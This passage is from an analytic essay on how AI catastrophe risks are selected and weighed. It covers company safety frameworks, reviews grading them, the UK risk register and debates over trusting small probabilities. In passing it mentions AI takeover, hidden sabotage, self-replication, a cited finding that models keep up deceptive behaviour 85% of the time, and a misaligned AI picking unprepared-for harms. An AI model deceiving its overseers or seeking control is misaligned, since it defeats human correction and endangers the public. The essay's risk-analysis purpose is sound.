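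Both companies also consider how much risk they add to what their rivals already cause. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI announces it publicly and that OpenAI stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic reports both the risk it adds and the risk if every company behaved as it does. Readers need the second figure because each company's addition can be small even when the combined risk is large. If ten similar companies together create a 5% risk of catastrophe, and any one of them could lower it only to 4.9% by stopping, each would report an addition of just 0.1%.

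### Two reviews of company practice

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published policies of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the software company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%.

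| Area | Median score | Score if a company adopted every best practice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Two of the weakest points affect which threats companies notice. Most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, because they worked from fixed categories such as weapons and hacking. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues want this limit expressed as a probability and a severity, for example "no more than a one-in-100,000 chance per year of killing 1,000 people." Companies instead used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without definitions that anyone could check.

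These totals are composite scores too, but Stelling and colleagues published all 780 individual grades with their reasons, so a reader who dislikes the weights can choose others. The grades measure what companies promised in writing, not what they did. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the evaluation, so a low score partly means that a company hadn't followed the graders' own model. The evaluation came out before Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 policies.

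*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) reviews unsolved problems across the whole risk management process, from planning to mitigation. It divides them into three kinds: a lack of scientific agreement, a conflict with established risk management, and a failure to apply methods that people already agree on. The distinction helps in deciding what to do next. More research could help when nobody knows how to measure a threat, but it won't help when a company already knows how to write a limit and hasn't published one.

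Selection starts before anyone assesses a risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the planning stage determines which kinds of impact get attention and how much risk counts as acceptable. They also found that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. A threat can therefore go untracked even though nobody has judged it improbable, mild or hard to measure.

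They warn that their catalog may list few problems in an area because people understand that area too poorly to say what the problems are. The same warning applies to company lists.

### The UK's reasonable worst case

Governments face the same choice for every kind of emergency. The UK's National Risk Register rates likelihood and impact separately and plots them on the kind of matrix discussed earlier. For each risk, planners describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario," the worst version they consider plausible after setting aside highly unlikely ones. They do this because hospitals and emergency services need a definite scenario to prepare for, and preparing for the worst imaginable version of every risk would be unaffordable.

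However, this step uses probability to choose the severity. Suppose a pandemic has a 5% chance of doing $2 trillion of harm and a 0.1% chance of doing $1,000 trillion. Planners who set aside the second version as too unlikely will rate only the first, which has an expected harm of $100 billion, and leave out the second, which has an expected harm of $1 trillion. The register's separate numbers for likelihood and impact could both be accurate, but most of the expected harm would be missing.

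AI has mostly been outside the matrix. The register's 2023 edition listed it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem, and described it without rating its likelihood and impact. In 2025, the government moved chronic risks to a separate analysis. AI can still worsen acute emergencies in the register, such as cyberattacks, but a reader can't look up how losing control of AI compares with a flood or a pandemic. Treating AI as a chronic risk makes some sense for gradual changes like job losses but fits a sudden AI catastrophe poorly.

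In its 2021 report *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a House of Lords committee criticized the system behind the register. The committee was concerned that the government neglected unlikely risks with extreme consequences and looked only two years ahead. The government later extended the period to five years for risks that nobody causes on purpose. A longer period can raise a risk's likelihood rating even if its yearly chance stays the same. A disaster with a 0.05% chance each year has about a 0.1% chance over two years and 0.25% over five, so the longer period moves it out of the register's lowest likelihood band.

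The following table lists the main criteria and their effects on the choice of threats:

| Criterion | Used by | Threats it favors | Threats it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests can measure the ability | OpenAI | Hacking, help with biological weapons | Hidden sabotage, self-replication, nuclear weapons |
| Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI | Pandemics, attacks on power grids | Fraud, biased hiring software |
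| Existential or globally destabilizing harm | Anthropic | AI takeover, new biological weapons | Large cyberattacks that society would survive |
| Impossible without advanced AI | OpenAI | Novices making weapons | Harms people could already cause as cheaply and widely |
| Immediate or impossible to undo | OpenAI | Sudden attacks, runaway AI progress | Slow harms that later policies could reverse |
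| Named by regulators | EU code | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control | Threats that neither regulators nor the company thought of |
| Worst version that is still plausible | UK register | Severe forms of familiar emergencies | The rarest and most extreme forms |

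## Keeping the numbers separate, and the case against trusting small probabilities

Readers of a company's threat list often can't tell why something is missing from it. The obvious remedy is to record each judgement separately and combine them only when a decision requires it. This takes more work than giving each threat a single score. It also gives very small probabilities a visible role in decisions, which some critics think they shouldn't have.

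### A worksheet instead of a score

A worksheet has one row for each scenario and separate columns for probability, severity and tractability. Next to each probability, the team should write the period it covers and the precautions assumed. Next to each tractability figure, the team should write the action and budget it is based on, since a government can manage some threats that a charity with $1 million can't.

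The order in which the team uses the columns matters. If it first drops every scenario in which the budget would remove less than 1% of the risk, the running example loses loss of control (0.5%). The money then goes to the pandemic, where it prevents $20 billion of harm instead of the $50 billion it would prevent if spent on loss of control. If the team starts with severity and keeps every scenario that could do at least $1,000 billion of harm, both stay. Low tractability often means only that nobody has found a good countermeasure yet, and nobody will look for one once the scenario has been dropped. The severity screen should be used to protect the worst scenarios from early removal, not to eliminate milder ones, which may still deserve cheap precautions.

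Multiplying the columns makes sense once someone has named a decision and a budget, because the same disagreement can matter for one decision but not another. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median probability of near-extinction by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. If these were probabilities of loss of control, spending $10 billion on it would prevent $19 billion of harm by the first estimate and $150 billion by the second. Either estimate justifies the spending if the alternative is to keep the money. If the alternative is to spend it on the pandemic, the pandemic is narrowly the better choice by the superforecasters' estimate, while loss of control is the better choice by the experts'.

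*High level overview on how to go about estimating p doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends that people set the probability thresholds at which their decision would change before doing any detailed analysis. If the thresholds are 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate lies between them, more research on the probability is wasted.

The planner should also check whether the ranking holds when several inputs change at once. Halving the probability of loss of control to 0.5% reduces the benefit to $25 billion, and lowering the share of the risk removed from 0.5% to 0.3% reduces it to $30 billion. Either change alone leaves loss of control ahead of the pandemic, but making both reduces the benefit to $15 billion, which puts the pandemic first.

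### Dark Speculation, step by step

A team can also have different people write the scenarios and make the estimates. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for AI, modeled on terrorism insurance. A US government program asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta spreads radioactive cesium about 10 kilometers downwind. The scenario specifies the time of day, the wind and the amount of explosive. The program asks only about losses, whereas Carpenter and colleagues also want estimates of probability.

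They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined and those that "God alone knows." Speculation moves events from the last group into the second. The procedure has six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, a nonprofit or an insurer, writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe. In an example from the paper, a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and spreads it in New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 riders.
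2. A separate community of underwriters, people experienced in pricing risks, estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real incidents and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a total for every risk that anyone has observed or imagined.
5. It publishes the story and the separate estimates of frequency and loss.
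6. It writes another story and repeats the process.

The total in step 4 is an expected loss. Suppose real AI accidents happen once in ten years and cost $10 billion each, or $1 billion a year on average. The underwriters think an imagined disaster has a 1% chance each year and would cost $500 billion, which adds $5 billion, for a total of $6 billion a year. An analyst who doesn't speculate formally might have a 20% chance of thinking of that disaster anyway. On average, this analyst's estimate falls short of the total by:

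**(1 − chance of thinking of it) × frequency × average loss**

Here that is 0.8 × 0.01 × $500 billion, or $4 billion a year.

The formula measures how far the analyst's estimate is from the underwriters' estimates, rather than how far it is from the truth. The model assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, so it can't show that formal speculation makes estimates more accurate. If the underwriters had overestimated the imagined disaster a hundredfold, the analyst's estimate would have been closer to the truth than theirs.

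Carpenter and colleagues keep writers and underwriters independent mainly to guard against exaggerated fear, which could produce a false "red line event," an estimate so high that a regulator would ban or delay an AI system because of it. Suppose nine stories about one kind of risk have an average expected loss of $2 billion a year, and the tenth describes a $10 trillion catastrophe. If the underwriters share the writers' alarm and put its chance at 1% a year, its expected loss is $100 billion, and the average rises to $11.8 billion. If they examine the story skeptically and settle on 0.01%, its expected loss is $1 billion, and the average falls to $1.9 billion. The danger is greatest early on, when there are few stories to average. Had the frightening story been the second one, alarmed underwriters would have raised the average to $51 billion.

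Independence allows the underwriters to be skeptical but doesn't guarantee that their skepticism is accurate. In the model, their estimate of frequency falls as the writers exaggerate more, but only by assumption. Real underwriters might not be able to tell an exaggerated catastrophe from a genuine one. If they lowered the probability of every story because it was terrible, they would be letting severity affect their estimates, as frightened people do when they raise the probability of terrible events.

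The proposal also treats tractability separately. A useful story contains at least one point where someone could have prevented the loss by acting differently. In the subway story, a monitoring system could detect the terrorist's requests to the AI, and security agencies could then check laboratories for the materials. The agency should keep commissioning stories as long as the next one's expected benefits, including better estimates and new countermeasures, exceed the cost of writing and underwriting it.

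Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much detail a story needs. The exact Atlanta attack, at 11 a.m. on September 19, 2023, had practically no chance of happening, so the underwriters have to price a class of similar attacks, and someone must decide how wide that class is. If two classes overlap, adding their expected losses counts some harm twice. Publishing stories could also teach attackers, or help a misaligned AI system choose a harm that nobody has prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories private, which would make outside checking harder. They report no trial of the full procedure for AI, and say the best way to test its value is to use it.

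### Why estimates need scenarios

Touzet and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, since they define risk modeling as the "tight coupling" of scenario building and estimation. They argue that estimates alone give an incomplete picture of risk, and that weighing trade-offs requires estimates as well as scenarios. They also say that AI companies measure what existing tests can measure, when they should work out how harm could occur and use that to decide what to measure.

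A causal map also changes the probability estimates. Suppose an AI company has two safeguards against misuse, each failing 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1% of attempts. But a map may show that the same trick defeats both. If the second safeguard fails 80% of the time once the first has failed, both fail in 8% of attempts. An estimator who saw only the two test results would probably report 1%. Touzet and colleagues give a related example about phishing, fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing passwords. Attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so a model that treats every attempt as independent and identical will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

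Carpenter and colleagues' proposal to separate the people is compatible, on the main point, with Touzet and colleagues' proposal to connect the documents. An underwriter needs the scenario writer's causal map, including which steps depend on which, but doesn't need the writer's opinion of how likely the catastrophe is.

The two papers differ in how they treat discussion between scenario writers and underwriters. Touzet and colleagues want writers to build scenarios that others can quantify, which will usually take some back and forth. Carpenter and colleagues also expect each group to improve the other's work over time, but their formal model leaves this interaction out. A workable compromise is to let underwriters send written questions about missing steps, but hide their numbers from the writers until the scenario is final. Otherwise, a writer who learns that a scenario was assigned a probability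 of 0.01% may rewrite it until it sounds more likely.

Touzet and colleagues value numbers because people can compare them, break them into parts, check them against new data and attach a confidence level to them. They don't claim that numbers are more accurate than words, and they warn of quantitative bias, the tendency to give precise-looking figures too much weight.

### The case that extinction probabilities are unusable

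Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think this bias is already distorting the debate. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic. Inductive estimates rely on similar past events, as when an insurer uses the accident records of similar drivers, and deductive estimates rely on a trusted theory. Estimates of asteroid risk use both, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Human extinction from AI has no comparable past events and no such theory, so forecasters are left with subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers."

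Those estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters, a quarter put it at 1% or more, and a quarter gave estimates too close to zero to see on the chart.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't show whom to trust about very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. They would have to answer about 100 million questions before the first was 95% likely to have the better log score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

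These numbers depend heavily on the setup, in which only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1% and the forecasters answer different sets of questions, so luck affects them differently. If both answered the same questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough for the log score. A tournament on storms or software flaws could ask that many. The deeper objection still holds, though, because someone who is good at forecasting storms may have no skill at forecasting extinction.

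Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. They think the log score's heavy penalty for wrongly ruling something out also encourages unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range, though they note that, strictly, it encourages reporting the average. Someone who thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should report about 1%, which looks high next to 0.01% but is the right number to multiply by the harm. Their point about who becomes a forecaster is harder to answer.

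Much of the argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and "experienced forecasters feel that it's 3%" is a poor reason to stop companies from releasing AI models openly. The objection is weaker when a foundation is choosing grants or a company is choosing tests, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

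One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a policy should also work well if the risk turns out to be high. This seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, which is a defensible view about government power but not evidence that the risk is low.

Another reader pointed out that AI lacks a clear "no precautions" baseline. People can estimate the chance that an asteroid would hit Earth if nobody tried to deflect it. But companies make AI systems more controllable partly because customers want products that do what they are told, so it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean.

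### Catastrophes anyone could name

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to trusting small probabilities for a different reason. He criticizes longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, particularly for relying on the "time of perils" hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall by several orders of magnitude and stay low for perhaps a million years. Some longtermists defend such claims by saying that even a 1% chance of their being true would make the stakes enormous.

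Thorstad calls the problem with this defense the naming game. Anyone can invent more high-stakes possibilities, such as a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and give each a "modest" 1%. The classic example is Pascal's Wager, which recommends believing in God because of a possible infinite reward. Critics reply that a different god might punish believers. Naming more gods on each side doesn't settle the question, so people have to argue about which possibilities are more plausible.

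Arithmetic supports Thorstad. If a thousand detailed futures are mutually exclusive, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so they average at most 0.1%. Giving any one of them a much higher probability requires evidence. If a scenario requires three independent claims to be true, and a planner gives each a 1% chance, the scenario's probability is at most one in a million. At that probability, loss of control in the running example would rank below biased hiring software on expected harm.

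The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that Thorstad's published criticism invites people to pick the most credible theory and then calculate as if it were certainly true. Suppose a planner is 99% confident in a theory that implies a one-in-a-million probability of loss of control, and 1% confident in a theory that implies a 50% probability. The overall probability is about 0.5%, roughly 5,000 times what the first theory implies. To dismiss the danger, the planner has to show that the second theory's probability is negligible, not just that the theory is probably false.

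Chappell is right about the averaging, but that doesn't explain where the 1% comes from. He says his numbers were only illustrations and weren't meant to persuade someone who finds the theory absurd. He also argues that people start from different views of what is plausible, so neither side can simply put the burden of proof on the other. He adds that refusing to assign a number usually amounts to treating the probability as zero.

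Other participants in the exchange pointed out that an expected value is a sum over every possibility, so one large positive term doesn't settle the total if others are negative. They added that giving some weight to every theory can make an answer worse, because theories chosen without evidence can outweigh the correct one, especially if they are extreme. For example, if seven-year-olds were asked for the exponent in the law relating gravity to distance, and 60% correctly chose −2, 20% chose −20 and 20% chose −200, the average would be about −45.

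Screening scenarios by severity has a serious problem, because people can make up severe scenarios faster than a team can assess them. It is more sensible to admit only scenarios that have a causal route with some evidence for its steps. Loss of control meets this requirement better than endless carols do. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study suggesting that AI models keep up deceptive behavior 85% of the time. That supports one step, but Lohn stresses how much remains unknown about when models would deceive people and how society would respond. A step-by-step scenario of the kind Touzet and colleagues recommend shows which steps have probabilities based on evidence and which are guesses.

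Some people think even a well-supported probability can be too small to act on. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, describes a principle it calls recklessness: for any prize you could have for certain, and any probability, however tiny, that probability of winning some larger finite prize would be better. Ordinary expected-value reasoning implies this if there is no limit to how good a prize can be. People who reject it sometimes ignore probabilities below a cutoff. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton five in ten quadrillion (10¹⁶). In the running example, removing 0.5% of a 1% risk changes the outcome with a probability of one in 20,000, which is well above both cutoffs. The objection becomes relevant when a single donor pays for a tiny part of the work, or when a case depends on several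 speculative claims at once.

### Measuring ignorance with a die

Lohn accepts that experts know little about AI catastrophes and proposes measures that show how little. Imagine a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star, two are blank and the other three are unknown. Three questions about the next roll have different answers:

- **Probability:** One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.
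- **Belief:** Only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6.
- **Plausibility:** Only two of the six sides definitely have no star, so a star remains possible on 4/6.

The gap between belief and plausibility is 3/6, the share of sides nobody has seen. If someone turned the die over, both measures would move to the true probability. The estimate of 1/3 assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. If each hidden side were equally likely to be a star or blank, the estimate would be (1 + 1.5)/6, or about 42%. Belief and plausibility don't depend on any assumption about the hidden sides.

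For AI, Lohn suggests asking experts for three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Lohn gets the probability by dividing the first by the sum of the first two, which again gives 1/3.

Two experts who both give a catastrophe a 25% probability may mean very different things. One may assign 0.25 to the evidence for it, 0.75 to the evidence against it and 0 to ignorance, which means they consider a catastrophe fairly implausible. The other may assign 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which means they know almost nothing and can't rule a catastrophe out. Experts may also agree about the evidence for a catastrophe even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. A skeptic with numbers of 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.1%, while a worried expert with 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998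 has a probability of 25%. They disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and about how much they don't know.

Combining experts is harder. Suppose one is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The result depends on what the rest of each opinion means and on which rule the analyst chooses:

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
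|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |

In the last two rows, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.03, and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other weights by their sum, 0.71. Lohn calls the variety of results an important shortcoming. Both rules also require independent experts, and people who have read the same papers about AI aren't independent.

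These measures are informative but can't replace a probability in a budget. For the expert with numbers of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, the estimated harm prevented by spending $10 billion on loss of control would range from $5 billion, using belief, to $4,985 billion, using plausibility. Ranking threats by plausibility would also reward the naming game, because a scenario that nobody has studied has almost no evidence against it. Lohn avoids this problem by recommending that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and add two questions, one about the strength of the evidence for the outcome and one about the strength of the evidence against it. The answers would fit in two more columns of the worksheet.

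### Whether unreliable numbers justify blending

These objections support giving wider probability ranges and recording the evidence behind them, but none supports a composite score. If a probability could be wrong by a factor of 100, so could any product that includes it, and the product doesn't show where the uncertainty came from. Replacing the probability with a rating from 1 to 5 makes the problem worse, because the rating rests on the same weak evidence and readers can no longer see how weak it is.

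But ranges create their own problem. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* discusses an example from the philosopher Adam Elga in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers think the right degree of belief that toothpaste comes next is a range, such as 10 to 80%. Suppose one bet wins $15 if the next item is toothpaste and loses $10 otherwise, while a second bet loses $10 if it is toothpaste and wins $15 otherwise. Together they win $5 whatever happens. Each bet loses money on average at some probabilities in the range, so a person who refuses any bet that might be a bad one will refuse both and give up a certain $5. A planner with a wide range therefore still needs a rule for choosing.

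Narayanan and Kapoor offer such a rule when they recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Suppose a government can spend $10 billion on research into controlling AI or on better security at AI companies, which also prevents ordinary theft. The table gives invented benefits in billions of dollars:

| Probability of loss of control | Control research | Security |
|---:|---:|---:|
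| 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 13 |
| 0.3% | 15 | 15 |
| 1% | 50 | 22 |
| 3% | 150 | 42 |

Security is worth its cost in every row, so the government can approve it without settling the probability. That is a good reason to look for such policies first. But if the government can afford only one of the two, the better choice still depends on whether the average probability is above 0.3%. If it chooses security because it distrusts all the estimates, and the average is really 1%, it gives up $28 billion of benefit.

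### What separation costs

Keeping the numbers separate means estimating more of them. The running example needs 15 inputs instead of five scores, or 45 if each input has a low, a central and a high value. With all three values, the 24 risks in the expert survey would need 216. The thresholds can reduce this work. With a $10 billion budget, fraud, the grid attack and biased hiring software would not be worth funding even if their benefits were 50% larger than estimated, so the team can leave those estimates rough and concentrate on the pandemic and loss of control.

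More numbers also give people more to argue about. A committee may agree that a threat rates "4 out of 5" even though one member thinks it likely and another thinks it improbable but terrible. Hiding that disagreement can allow the committee to act. If its members have to agree on a probability first, they may never decide. They can often skip that step by checking whether all their estimates lead to the same choice. When the estimates lead to different choices, keeping the numbers separate will delay the decision, sometimes for a good reason.

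Separate numbers are also easy to quote selectively. An AI company can cite the 1%, and a campaigner can cite the $1,000,000 billion. People also misread probabilities given on their own. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes a market strategist who told CNBC that the odds of AI destroying humanity by mid-century were 50/50. He was stating his personal confidence, but viewers could easily have taken it for a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%.

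Using different people for writing and estimating takes more time and loses some knowledge. The person who wrote a scenario about attacks on power grids may know more about such attacks than any underwriter. The team can ask the writer for a sealed estimate and compare it with the underwriters' figure once both are final. A large gap would be worth investigating before anyone spends money. A team that has to respond to an attack within an hour has no time for any of this and should use a rough score it prepared beforehand.
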